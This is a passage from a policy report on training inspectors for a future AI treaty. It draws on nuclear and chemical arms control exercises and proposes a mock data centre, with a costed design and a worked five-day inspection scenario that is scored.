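The control team also planted evidence by setting off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and adding radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. Adding the gases directly to samples let the team test the laboratory without contaminating the countryside. But the sampling equipment in the field never had to capture the gas, so the test showed little about whether that equipment would have worked.

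The inspectors marked 29 areas of interest and narrowed them to two, a hillside with a locked door and the quarry. They spent days on sampling and gravity measurements at the door, which appears to have been a decoy. They found the decisive gases at the quarry, though that evidence was partly ambiguous because limestone can produce one of the gases naturally.

The exercise ends with a review. For the year after its exercise in Jordan, the CTBTO planned two workshops, with reports from participants and outside evaluators, followed by an action plan for its member states. Experts who had watched the exercise had already criticized some inspectors for missing obvious signs, and the team for taking too few samples, misjudging travel times and not studying its data closely enough before setting out.

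### A week in Freedonia

Most inspectorates cannot spend years preparing a single exercise, but a small group can do a lot in a two-week course. The newsletter of ISPO (2006), the Brookhaven National Laboratory office that handles American support for IAEA safeguards, describes one held at the laboratory in June 2006. It trained 12 IAEA inspectors, with five IAEA instructors, in the visits that the Additional Protocol allows.

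The inspectors spent a week in Vienna studying the law and preparing for the visits. They then flew to Long Island in New York, which stood in for "Freedonia", an invented state without nuclear weapons. Brookhaven was Freedonia's main research centre, and "Sylvania", a large nuclear-armed neighbour, lay to the west. The inspectors received maps, satellite photographs, Freedonia's declarations about the site and a summary of its nuclear work.

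On Monday they toured two closed reactors and discussed how easily Freedonia could restart them. They spent the next two days inspecting three working facilities:

- A magnet workshop. Magnets are ordinary laboratory equipment, but strong ones can also separate uranium isotopes.
- A laser laboratory. The inspectors had to consider whether Freedonia could adapt legitimate lasers to enrich uranium.
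- A waste facility. It had a shielded chamber in which someone could have secretly processed nuclear material.

The inspectors wrote their reports on Thursday and presented them on Friday to their classmates, the instructors and the people who had played the Freedonian authorities. One of those role players, John Gilbert, then showed the inspectors how he had controlled what they saw. The instructors reviewed which of Freedonia's capabilities the inspectors had noticed and which they had missed.

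The host team included two former IAEA inspectors and had coached the laboratory's real staff in how to respond. Jorge Vallejo-Luna, a trainee with 16 years at the IAEA, called them the "toughest State authority and toughest operator I have ever seen". His remark compliments the role players, but it also suggests that experienced inspectors may not have met much resistance in the field. ISPO's article reports that instructors and trainees judged the course a success, but it gives no scores, and its author had assembled the host team.

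An AI inspectorate could copy this design almost unchanged. It would need three rooms with equipment that has both permitted and forbidden uses, a host team that knows how inspectors think, and a full day for writing.

### The test-ban field exercises

Unlike Freedonia, the CTBTO's exercises mainly test whether the organisation could carry out an inspection at all, though they also train people. The organisation has no real inspections to learn from because the treaty is not yet in force.

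The CTBTO held its first Integrated Field Exercise in 2008 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. In the scenario, the invented state of "Arcania" had recorded a tremor and a release of caesium but had not carried out a nuclear test. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 concludes successfully* reports that the 49 inspectors found no sign of a recent explosion and concluded that an earthquake was the most likely cause. They also found traces of real Soviet explosions, a more convincing distraction than an invented site would usually have, and had to work out that these were decades old.

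*Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) describes how the Arcanians bargained over every flight. They eventually let the inspectors measure radiation from a helicopter above a closed zone, but without cameras or binoculars. At one point the two sides discussed putting blinds over the windows. The organisers wanted to find out whether the draft inspection manual, which diplomats had negotiated in Vienna, would work in the field.

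*CTBTO Integrated Field Exercise*, a paper by four research fellows in a collection from the CTBTO (2026), compares the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. Another dispute in Kazakhstan arose when the host tried to keep inspectors away from land outside a restricted site, which the treaty does not allow, and told them to "take it or leave it". The two sides and the head of the CTBTO had to negotiate a compromise. The fellows also report that bad weather delayed the first flight by several days and that problems with diesel fuel cut off the camp's electricity. In Jordan, rodents chewed through cables and destroyed some data.

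The third exercise ran in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. The CTBTO had originally planned to hold it in Sri Lanka in 2025 (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant that the participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). Some played the states that had asked for the inspection. The scenario's writers had planted physical evidence but no nuclear material. Outside evaluators took part, and the organisers shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the cost and the size of the search area.

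| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About three weeks | Five weeks | Six weeks |
| People | Nearly 200 | About 200 | About 250 |
| Search area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| Cost | About $6 million | $10–20 million | N$150 million, roughly $9 million |
| Outcome | No explosion found; host innocent | Strong evidence found; host guilty | Evaluation still to come |

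Published figures for the cost of the Jordan exercise differ. Kimball, in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, estimated it at $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. Mackby reports that the organisation spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in money and equipment. With 40 inspectors, the cost was between about $260,000 and $500,000 per inspector.

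The number of techniques tested also rose, but perhaps by less than the fellows suggest. They count eight of the treaty's 17 techniques in Kazakhstan and 15 in Jordan. Their Kazakhstan list omits argon sampling and electrical measurements, which the CTBTO says inspectors used there, so Mackby's figure of ten is probably right. Drilling costs too much, so neither exercise tested it.

### Inspectors on call

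The CTBTO does not plan to employ permanent inspectors for on-site inspections, because such inspections would be rare. The treaty instead provides for a roster of trained people who have other jobs. In the Jordan scenario, the inspectors had six days to reach the country after the executive council approved the inspection. Until the treaty takes effect, the CTBTO calls the people it trains for this role "surrogate inspectors". Governments nominate them, and the organisation trains them between the large exercises.

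Some of this training is in writing and management. Before the Namibia exercise, 13 people took a four-day course in Vienna on how inspection team leaders should report, according to the CTBTO. Inspectors also practise in smaller "build-up" exercises. The CTBTO held three of these in the two years before the Jordan exercise, but the head of the Jordan control team still thought the inspectors would have benefited from more preparation.

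An AI inspectorate would need permanent staff for regular chip counts, but a roster would suit the rare visits a treaty might allow to suspected secret sites, which could take more experts than the inspectorate employs. The roster would have to be much larger than the team. If only 60% of its members could leave their jobs at six days' notice, the inspectorate would need at least 67 members to send 40, and more to be sure of having every speciality.

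### Chemical plants and warheads

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also have to prepare for an inspection that may never happen. In a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of breaking the treaty, inspectors would have up to 84 hours at the site unless the host agreed to more. No state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

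In the late 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Britain carried out mock challenge inspections at some of its own military sites to find out how much it could show without revealing secrets. The results helped shape its position on managed access in the negotiations. A state considering an AI treaty could do the same at a government computing centre, without waiting for another country to agree.

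The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) explains that the organisation, which oversees the convention, now has to keep its member states informed about whether it is ready. An earlier OPCW report (2022) describes a recent focus on small teams drawn from different parts of the organisation, with regular specialised training. According to that report, real missions outside the routine programme exposed problems in procedures and short-notice travel. The CTBTO has had no such missions and can find these problems only through exercises.

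The OPCW also trains the inspected side. At a course in Malaysia for officials from Asian countries, participants carried out a mock inspection at a working industrial plant, according to Indian Chemical News. The organisers grouped countries with similar chemical industries so that officials could share their experience. The exercise was practice for routine inspections, which hosts have less reason to resist than challenge inspections.

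In nuclear disarmament exercises, inspectors practise verifying something too secret for them to see. The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, studied how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another had dismantled a warhead. The two countries swapped roles for the main exercise in 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed state called "Torland" and took apart an imitation bomb that contained a radioactive cobalt source instead of plutonium. British experts played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". They had to work without information that their own country guards closely, while the Norwegians had to protect a fictional weapon design. The partners held a second exercise, on managed access, in Britain in 2010.

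France and Germany then ran NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. International teams had to establish that no nuclear material had gone missing while the host dismantled a warhead out of their sight. They checked the dismantling area beforehand and monitored what went in and came out. The network taps described earlier would similarly monitor what enters and leaves a data centre.

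Neither series could show that the method would work on a real warhead. But because the sites held no weapon secrets, people from countries without nuclear weapons could take part and look for flaws in the procedures.

### Rivals testing methods together

Rival states can also test their instruments on real nuclear explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance, so they wanted to put a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the size of the explosion can be calculated from how fast the cable shortens. Soviet scientists preferred seismic measurements, which need no access to the hole.

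In the Joint Verification Experiment, the 1988 exchange between test sites, the two countries tried both methods on two explosions, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in September. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an article on what nuclear verification can teach people working on AI, includes a photograph of both countries' flags on the tower in Nevada.

The experiment gave both governments measurements of the same explosion and practical experience of hosting the other side's experts. It was not a mock inspection, because both sides knew where the bomb was and when it would explode, and nobody was trying to hide anything. It therefore could not show how well either method would detect cheating. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

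Relations between the two countries were improving quickly at the time, so the experiment may have mattered less than the politics. Panda and his co-author, James McKeon, argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. Still, the experiment dealt with a technical objection that opponents of ratification could otherwise have kept raising.

Such contacts can continue after the politics change. At the 2008 exercise, Johnson met a Russian who had helped test nuclear weapons at Semipalatinsk during the Cold War and had returned to help verify a ban on testing.

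### Table-top, mock site or working site

Organisers can hold an exercise on paper, at a site equipped for the purpose, or at a place where people do real work. The comparison below is a judgement based on the cases above. The CTBTO's exercises are closest to the middle row, though they use real terrain.

| Type | Realism | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top, such as the mock state evaluation at Monterey | Good practice in reasoning, bargaining and writing; no equipment to fail and no room to search | Low: a few staff and some invented documents | Easy, since nothing in it is real |
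| Mock site, such as NuDiVe | Real instruments and searches, and the staff can plant almost anything; trainees know it is artificial | From moderate to millions of dollars | Fairly easy; different nationalities can take part |
| Working site, such as Freedonia | Real machines, noise and employees; the staff cannot plant anything that would disrupt work | Modest if the operator lends the site | Hardest, since the host has real secrets to protect as well as invented ones |

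Trainees should probably go through them in that order. Several of the mistakes in Jordan, such as misjudging journeys and reviewing too little data, could have come to light around a table with a good map, so it was wasteful to discover them with 200 people in the desert.

Unlike the other two, a working site has equipment in legitimate use. At Freedonia, the inspectors had to judge what else a state could do with the magnets and lasers that scientists were using for research. When exercise staff plant every clue themselves, they tend to make every object in the room relevant to the inspection.

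### How exercises mislead

A scenario can be too easy because its designers don't want to spend $10 million on an exercise in which the inspectors search the wrong place for a month. Ward Hawkins, the head of the Jordan task force, wanted events to follow in an order that would narrow the search, and the control team stepped in to make sure the exercise met its objectives. That is sensible if the aim is to try out 15 techniques, but it means the inspectors' success is weak evidence of how often they would catch a real cheat.

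Even without such help, one success would prove very little. If a team's true chance of detecting a violation is p, it will detect n violations in a row with probability p^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest value of p that a perfect record leaves plausible:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If inspectors find the violation in a single exercise, that result shows with 95% confidence only that their detection probability is at least 5%. Ten successes in a row raise that lower bound to 74%, and an inspectorate would need 59 in a row to raise it to 95%. At the lower cost estimate for the Jordan exercise, 59 field exercises would cost about $600 million. An inspectorate that wants to know its detection probability should therefore run many small exercises, and use the rare large ones to test whether the equipment arrives and the team can work together.

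Some of the hosts should be innocent, as Arcania was. Otherwise a team that accused every host would have a perfect record.

Hosts may also cooperate too much. The senior Maridian said it usually took three weeks to get permission for the heavy machines the inspectors wanted for sampling the ground, but the machines arrived within days because a realistic delay would have taken up too much of the month-long exercise. Role players may also be reluctant to obstruct inspectors they will have dinner with afterwards. One remedy would be to give the host team an invented secret and score the team on whether the inspectors discover it. But a host who blocks everything is no more useful, since the inspectors would never get to use their instruments. The control team has to decide beforehand how much obstruction to allow.

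The most damaging failure is to learn a lesson and not act on it, and the CTBTO's record on this is mixed. After the supply problems in Kazakhstan, it packed its equipment so that inspectors could use it straight from the containers, and the fellows report that this solved the problem in Jordan. In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, John Walker, the head of the Jordan evaluation, said that the exercise had clearly improved on 2008. Walker had led the Arcanian team in Kazakhstan, so he was not a complete outsider. Some of the improvement came from American experts, whose government had not taken part in 2008.

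However, equipment broke down in both exercises, and experts in Jordan thought the organisation should have run it more often during storage. The next full test of any remedy came twelve years later, when many of the people who had seen the problem would have left. A new inspectorate could assign each lesson to a named person and test the remedy in a small drill within a few months.

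## Building a mock data centre for AI inspectors

To run an exercise like Freedonia for AI, an inspectorate would need a data centre where exercise staff could remove chips, alter records and tell the employees what to say. Nobody appears to have built one for training inspectors. The closest equivalent belongs to Lucid Computing, a startup that has arranged for outsiders to attack its verification equipment.

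### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project inside a government-funded research institute whose clusters continue to run their normal workloads. The first version adds monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each. It is meant to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded on them. For example, the system checks how the chips are used by comparing a signed list of declared jobs with power and network readings.

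Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute runs the red team, which tries to defeat it, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The two sides agree the publication rules before testing begins, and failures are published along with successes. An inspectorate could likewise separate a course's instructors from the staff who write its mock inspections, since instructors tend to test what they have taught.

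Lucid has given itself 18 months to meet some measurable targets. The system should estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, detect when someone moves the chips without permission, and flag network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid does not appear to have published any results yet. It concedes that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved how to scale up to 100,000, and that the system can't detect undeclared computers.

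The testbed also tests devices rather than inspectors, who could miss a locked door even if every power sensor works. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* offers a place to practise inspecting a site. It gives researchers free use of one cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they learn. Visitors can practise physical audits and see real cable paths and access controls. The cabinet is not guaranteed to include AI chips and lacks the fast links that a training cluster needs, but a small class could start there almost at once.

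### Trial audits so far exist only as proposals

Several groups held AI exercises in 2026, but none seems to have included an inspection. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played Cabinet members facing an AI-enabled incident. *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes students negotiating an invented treaty on AI. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, but the 40 or so people who attended were there to plan research.

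*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the most specific proposal for trial audits, as part of an international AI agency that would grow in five phases. Trial audits of data centres come last, after shared safety tests, common standards and lighter monitoring, such as checking that companies have published the documents they promised. The audits would cover only the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The paper also proposes a register of chips that auditors would check at random, from the factories to the data centres.

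Leaving inspections until last makes political sense. The paper notes that the IAEA didn't settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. But a mock site has no trade secrets, so an inspectorate could hold trial audits there in the first phase to learn what it needs to ask for in the fifth phase.

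*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive. It also cites an auditing framework whose top level adds destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible. A mock data centre could show how much ordinary inspectors can verify before they need it.

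### What the site needs

The proposed design below is a hall of eight racks, each holding four servers with eight chips apiece. Most of the chips don't have to work, because trainees can read labels and count boards on dead hardware, and large electric heaters can stand in for the power draw and heat of working servers. Data-centre builders already use these heaters to test power and cooling before the servers arrive.

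| Part | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Four working servers of a current type; 28 server cases with real but dead boards | Trainees need live machines for measurement and many more to count |
| Networking | Working servers divided between two racks, with taps on the links | Cankaya notes that a tap between racks misses traffic that stays inside one |
| Power and cooling | A meter on each rack and one for the hall; heaters in the dead racks | Trainees can compare the total with the parts, in realistic heat |
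| Records | Chip register, job logs, checkpoints, repair tickets and delivery notes | Most discrepancies appear only when someone compares two documents |
| Building plans | Original drawings and a later set, with at least one change on site | Trainees practise looking for rooms that the plans leave out |
| Seals, cameras and taps | Mostly correct, with an occasional installation fault | Cankaya's system depends on inspectors confirming that devices are wired correctly |
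| Staff | A manager, two technicians and a security officer | Their accounts should differ a little even when nobody is lying |

People who have run a data centre should play the staff, because an actor could not explain why a repair took three days. The manager also needs an invented secret to protect, such as an unusual cooling design, so that the inspectors have to work under managed access.

The cost depends mainly on how many working chips the organisers buy. Suppose a server with eight H100 chips costs $300,000 and renting one chip costs $3 an hour. These are round planning assumptions, and prices change quickly, so a buyer should use a current offer instead. Buying 32 working servers would cost $9.6 million. Renting 256 chips for three weeks, two to create the records and one for the class, would cost about $390,000. The organisers would have to run 25 classes before buying became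 cheaper. At four classes a year, that would take six years, and the chips would be out of date by then.

A rental company won't let trainees pull out its boards, though. The organisers could buy four working servers for $1.2 million and rent 256 chips for two weeks each year, at about $260,000 a time, to produce real logs and power readings. They could alter the same records differently for each class. With another $500,000 for dead boards, racks and meters, and $1.2 million for eight staff, the first year would cost about $3.2 million, roughly a third of the lower estimate for the 2014 test-ban exercise in Jordan. From the second year, staff would be the largest expense.

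### A five-day inspection

The following exercise is an illustration that nobody has run. Its invented treaty requires operators to declare every training run above 10^21 operations. A real limit would be far higher, but the mock site's 256 chips, each achieving 40% of 10^15 operations a second, would need 31 years to reach 10^26, so a site this small needs a lower limit.

**The declaration.** The operator declares 256 chips in 32 servers and describes how they were used over the past 14 days. Servers 1 to 16 answered users' questions throughout. Servers 17 to 32 carried out one training run of 3.5 × 10^22 operations in the first eight days and were idle for the other six. The operator saved 1,000 checkpoints, which divide the run into 1,000 segments.

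**The inspectors' plan.** Six inspectors have five days. The host lets them open 12 servers, and the other 20 only if they confirm that something is missing. They decide to:

1. compare the building with its plans
2. open 12 servers chosen at random and check every chip in them
3. compare the power readings with the job log
4. rerun 45 of the 1,000 segments, also chosen at random
5. interview the manager and the technicians separately

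Rerunning the segments on 32 rented chips takes about 35 hours and costs about $3,300.

The exercise staff have planted four discrepancies. They have removed eight chips, two from each of four servers. The records leave out work that 64 chips did on five of the six idle days. The staff have also altered the records of 50 of the training run's segments. The fourth discrepancy, a battery room that the plans don't show, is innocent.

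The inspectors may do everything right and still miss something. The chance that none of the four incomplete servers is among the 12 they open is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 13%,

so they have an 87% chance of noticing that chips are missing. By the same reasoning, 45 reruns have a 91% chance of including an altered segment. Even if the power readings are certain to reveal the undeclared work, a faultless team would find all three violations only 78% of the time.

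The 12 servers include two of the incomplete ones, which are missing four chips between them. That entitles the team to open the other 20, where they find the remaining gaps. The power meters could not have revealed the missing chips, because eight chips at full load draw about 10 kilowatts. That is 3% of the hall's 333 kilowatts, well within the error that Lucid is aiming for.

The undeclared work is much easier to see in the power data. An idle chip in this hall draws 0.4 kilowatts and a busy one 1.3, so the 128 chips in servers 17 to 32 should have drawn 51 kilowatts while idle. For five days the meters showed 109. The extra 58 kilowatts correspond to 64 busy chips:

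58 / (1.3 − 0.4) ≈ 64

If those chips were training at the usual 40% of their peak speed, they performed 1.1 × 10^22 operations, eleven times the treaty's limit. The manager says technicians were testing the cooling. Neither technician remembers a test, and the maintenance log has no record of one.

Two of the 45 reruns don't match the operator's record, even when repeated on a second machine, so a faulty chip is an unlikely cause. The inspectors find batteries and no data cables in the battery room, and they record the room as a change to the building.

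**The score.** The exercise staff then compare the team's report with what they planted.

| Item | What the team did | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | Found all eight | 20 of 20 |
| Undeclared use | Gave the right chips and dates, but wrote that the operator "trained a secret model" | 15 of 20 |
| Altered records | Found two mismatches and repeated both | 20 of 20 |
| Battery room | Checked it and accused nobody | 10 of 10 |
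| Sampling | Chose at random, but gave the host the list of servers the evening before | 10 of 20 |
| Conduct and report | Respected managed access; left out the time of one reading | 8 of 10 |
| Total | | 83 of 100 |

The team lost five points for the secret model because a power meter can show that chips were busy but not what they produced. The sampling error was more serious, even though it did no harm this time, because a real host could have used the night to put chips back. Half the marks for sampling should depend on the method, whatever the team finds, or trainees will learn that they can rely on luck instead of care.

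### What 256 chips cannot teach

A small site makes some methods look better than they are. If two inspectors can open and check a server in 20 minutes, they can finish all 32 in under 11 hours. A campus with 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers, and the same pair would need about two working years to check them.

Power readings are the most misleading. In the exercise, they easily revealed 64 busy chips because those made up a quarter of the hall. A campus of 100,000 chips draws about 130 megawatts, and a 10% error in that figure corresponds to 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months. Trainees who have worked only in the small hall could become dangerously overconfident in power readings.

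Ordinary faults are also more frequent at a large site. If 5% of chips fail each year, a small hall has about 13 failures a year and the campus has 14 a day, so an empty slot that would be unusual in the hall is routine on the campus. Large sites often mix equipment as well. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 150,000 H100 chips and 50,000 of the newer H200 at a single site, Colossus 1. A campus may also have several buildings, thousands of taps and contractors who have never met. Lucid expects the number of devices, and checking that each is properly installed, to be the hardest part of scaling up.

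Organisers have three ways to make up for this:

| Remedy | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed commercial site | Working machines, real staff and ordinary faults | Staff can plant little, and customers' data is at risk |
| Simulated records | Any number of chips, over any period | Only the faults that its designers thought of |
| Decommissioned hall | Long aisles, real plans and freedom to plant anything | Old hardware with nothing running |

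Small clusters are the easiest to borrow. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has 248 H100 chips in Virginia for federal agencies, almost exactly as many as the hall in the exercise. Texas A&M, which helped to run the 2008 safeguards pilots, has about 760 H200 chips, judging by its entry in TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. Lambda, a cloud company, offers US agencies up to 2,048 chips for as short a time as a week, but that is only 2% of a large campus. A government could require the biggest operators to host a class for a day each year. They might resist, but Scher and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is present.

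Simulated records are the best way to reproduce the scale of a large data centre, since one engineer could generate a year of logs for 100,000 chips. The organisers should base them on an operator's real failure records, because otherwise the planted discrepancies will be the only irregularities in the data. Simulation may eventually extend to the building itself. Princeton SGS (2026), a university group that works on nuclear arms control, is developing virtual on-site inspections with a design studio and plans a demonstration with international participants in 2028.

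*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. David acknowledges not being an expert, but the conclusion fits the state of the equipment described earlier. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a hall is off and stays off, and a decommissioned hall would suit that exercise particularly well because it requires no working chips.

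A sensible order would be to build the small hall first, add simulated records within the first year, and take each class to a large working site for a day. A decommissioned hall can wait until someone offers one cheaply.

### Ageing equipment, results and the danger of teaching cheaters

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that chips go out of date within years or even months. With only four working servers, the site could replace one each year for about $300,000. The old ones would still be useful, since real data centres contain several generations of chips and trainees need to tell them apart. The training scenarios will probably go out of date faster than the hardware. A new way of spreading a training run over several sites would immediately make some planted discrepancies unrealistic, and buying new equipment would not fix them.

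The organisers also have to decide who sees the results. Lucid's policy of publishing every failure works for equipment because engineers can repair known flaws, but an inspectorate can't change a treaty that lets it open only 12 servers. It would be better to publish flaws in devices after their makers have fixed them, give member states the overall detection rates, and show individual scores only to the trainee and the instructors. A host that obtained individual scores could reject the best inspectors.

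Exercises could also teach people how to cheat. Staff who plant violations learn which ones inspectors miss, and role players learn how inspectors think. Some of these people will later work for governments. This risk is limited because a state with its own data centres and engineers can rehearse a deception at home. But it can't easily work out alone what inspectors will tolerate, such as how large a gap in the power data they will ignore. Exercises should therefore use different sample sizes and tolerances from real inspections. Course material can name the types of discrepancy, but only a few people should know how staff prepared each one, and they should change the scenarios often.

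### One shared site or matching national ones

A shared site would be cheaper and would show each side how the other's inspectors reason. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by working together on inspection techniques, which Tech Policy Press recommends as a lesson for Washington and Beijing. However, the exercise staff at a shared site would know everything each side's inspectors had missed, and each government would want to control those jobs. Export rules could also keep current chips out of the site.

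The political mood favours separate sites. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggests narrow steps, including "joint or parallel scenario exercises".

Each site would cost about $3 million, so the price of a second is hardly an obstacle. The greater risk is that the two sites start to teach different standards, so that a discrepancy that counts as a violation in one country passes as a clerical error in the other. The two governments could prevent this by exchanging a set of records with planted discrepancies every few months and comparing what their trainees found. Scher and colleagues note that the START I treaty required each side to share nearly all the data its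 missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment and formatting information needed to read it. AI records would likewise have to come with the software that opens them.

For a treaty between the United States and China, matching sites are therefore the better choice for mock inspections, as they are for the measurement course. The two countries should add a joint exercise in a third country once the exchanges work. An inspectorate with a hundred member states should have one site of its own, because most members have no large data centre and could not staff a national site. Their inspectors will also have to work in mixed teams anyway.

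## Deciding when a trainee is ready and keeping skills current

The team in the five-day exercise scored 83 out of 100, but an inspectorate can't use that score alone to decide whether to send the team's members to a real data centre. It also has to decide what each member must show, who will judge it, and how long a pass stays valid.

### From the course to working alone

After their first inspections with experienced colleagues, new IAEA inspectors must take more courses within a year or two, according to the IAEA Bulletin. Some cover measuring instruments in more depth, and others cover more complicated plants, such as those that handle uranium in bulk, where inspectors can't simply count items. The IAEA does not appear to have published the standard an inspector must meet before working unsupervised.

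The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects American power reactors for safety, has published its rules in detail. NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives trainees 24 months to qualify. Those who will be stationed at a single plant go through three phases:

1. Fundamental. They prepare for work at a reactor site.
2. Basic. They learn the ordinary duties under direct supervision.
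3. Apprentice. They do the daily work alone while a senior inspector teaches them the harder parts.

A mentor compares the trainee's work on each task with a written standard and notes what needs more practice. Before the third phase, the trainee's supervisor, or someone the supervisor chooses, watches the trainee work on site. At the end, the trainee carries out selected tasks under pressure in a simulation, in front of a board of at least three people.

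An AI inspectorate should copy the use of a board to decide whether a trainee is ready, because a mentor who has travelled with a trainee for a year will find it hard to fail them. The tasks set for trainees would have to differ, since reactor operators seldom behave like a state with a secret programme.

Supervised fieldwork is also a poor test of whether someone can detect cheating. If one inspection in fifty involves a violation, a trainee who goes on ten inspections has only an 18% chance of encountering any. The mentor can see whether the trainee follows procedure, stays polite under provocation and writes good notes, but only an exercise with planted violations can show what the trainee misses.

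### How accurately trained inspectors measure

Los Alamos reported results from new inspectors' measurement exercises as early as 1987, in *NDA (nondestructive assay) training for new IAEA inspectors at Los Alamos*. *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses* (Bonner, Geist and colleagues, 2009) gives detailed figures from five years of the laboratory's two-week course.

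The course ends with an exercise in which inspectors measure a list of declared items and decide which declarations to accept. They accept a declaration if the measured value is within three "historical deltas" of the declared value. The historical delta is the average difference between measured and declared values in earlier measurements of similar material by the same method. Instructors used to supply an estimated delta, but Bonner and colleagues replaced it with one calculated from the trainees' own results.

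| What inspectors measured | Average difference | Largest difference they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of pure plutonium, by the better analysis | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| Uranium enrichment, with a sodium iodide detector | 3.5% | 10% |
| Mass of impure plutonium | 10.7% | 32% |
| Mass of uranium | 12% | 36% |

The last row means that a trained inspector using this rule would probably accept a can from which someone had removed 30% of the uranium. A narrower limit would reject more honest declarations, as a strict tolerance does in recomputation. Bonner and colleagues think it is worse to set the limit too wide than too narrow, because inspectors can remeasure an item they wrongly rejected.

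Much of the variation comes from the material and the method. For pure plutonium, the average difference was 2.6% with one way of analysing the neutron counts and 6.8% with another, even though the trainees and detectors were the same. With impure material, the first analysis becomes unreliable and inspectors normally do better with the second. A course can therefore improve accuracy considerably by teaching people which analysis to use.

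The figures don't show how much the course helped, because Bonner and colleagues had no measurements from before it and no untrained comparison group. They tried to exclude results that didn't represent what the inspectors and instruments could do, and they expected experienced staff to do better with at least some of the methods.

An inspectorate can tell whether an error comes from the inspector or the instrument by having several teams measure the same items. If all the teams are wrong by the same amount, the method is probably at fault, but if only one is wrong, its members probably need more practice. Nuclear inspectors held an exercise of this kind at Ispra in Italy in July 1987, when eight from the IAEA and four from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, formed four independent teams. *High Enriched Uranium Physical Inventory Verification Exercise* reports that they successfully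 carried out every stage of an inventory check, from the sampling plan to the evaluation of the data. In another exercise, at Hanford in Washington state, two teams of experienced inspectors checked 80 samples that the operator had already measured carefully, according to *Development of evaluation methods for NDA data*.

AI instructors could give four teams the same set of altered training records. They should also test trainees before the course, which takes a day and would provide the before-and-after comparison that Los Alamos lacked.

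### What arms control bodies have published

An evaluation can measure whether trainees liked the course, what they know, how they perform in an exercise or how they perform in the field. A popular course may teach very little, but people often treat a good result on one of these measures as evidence of good results on the others.

| Measure | Example for AI inspectors | What arms control bodies have published |
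|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A questionnaire on the last day | Comments from participants, such as those on the 2008 pilots and the Freedonia exercise |
| Knowledge | A written test on the treaty | Descriptions of tests, but apparently no pass rates |
| Performance in an exercise | The share of planted violations that a team finds | The Los Alamos measurement results; criticism of the teams in Jordan |
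| Performance in the field | The share of real violations that inspectors find | Apparently no detection rates |

*The Systematic Approach to Training* (Weichselbraun, Ticevic and colleagues, 2014) reports that the IAEA's training section evaluates its courses with the widely used Kirkpatrick model. The model covers what participants thought of a course, what they learned, whether they then worked differently and whether the organisation benefited. The IAEA does not appear to have published the results of these evaluations.

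The OPCW gives its member states a detailed list of training. In the year to July 2025, eleven new inspectors completed their mandatory courses and certifications, and thirteen inspectors practised reconnaissance, sampling and evidence handling around live chemical agents. Evaluators assessed that exercise, but the list records only who attended, not how well they did.

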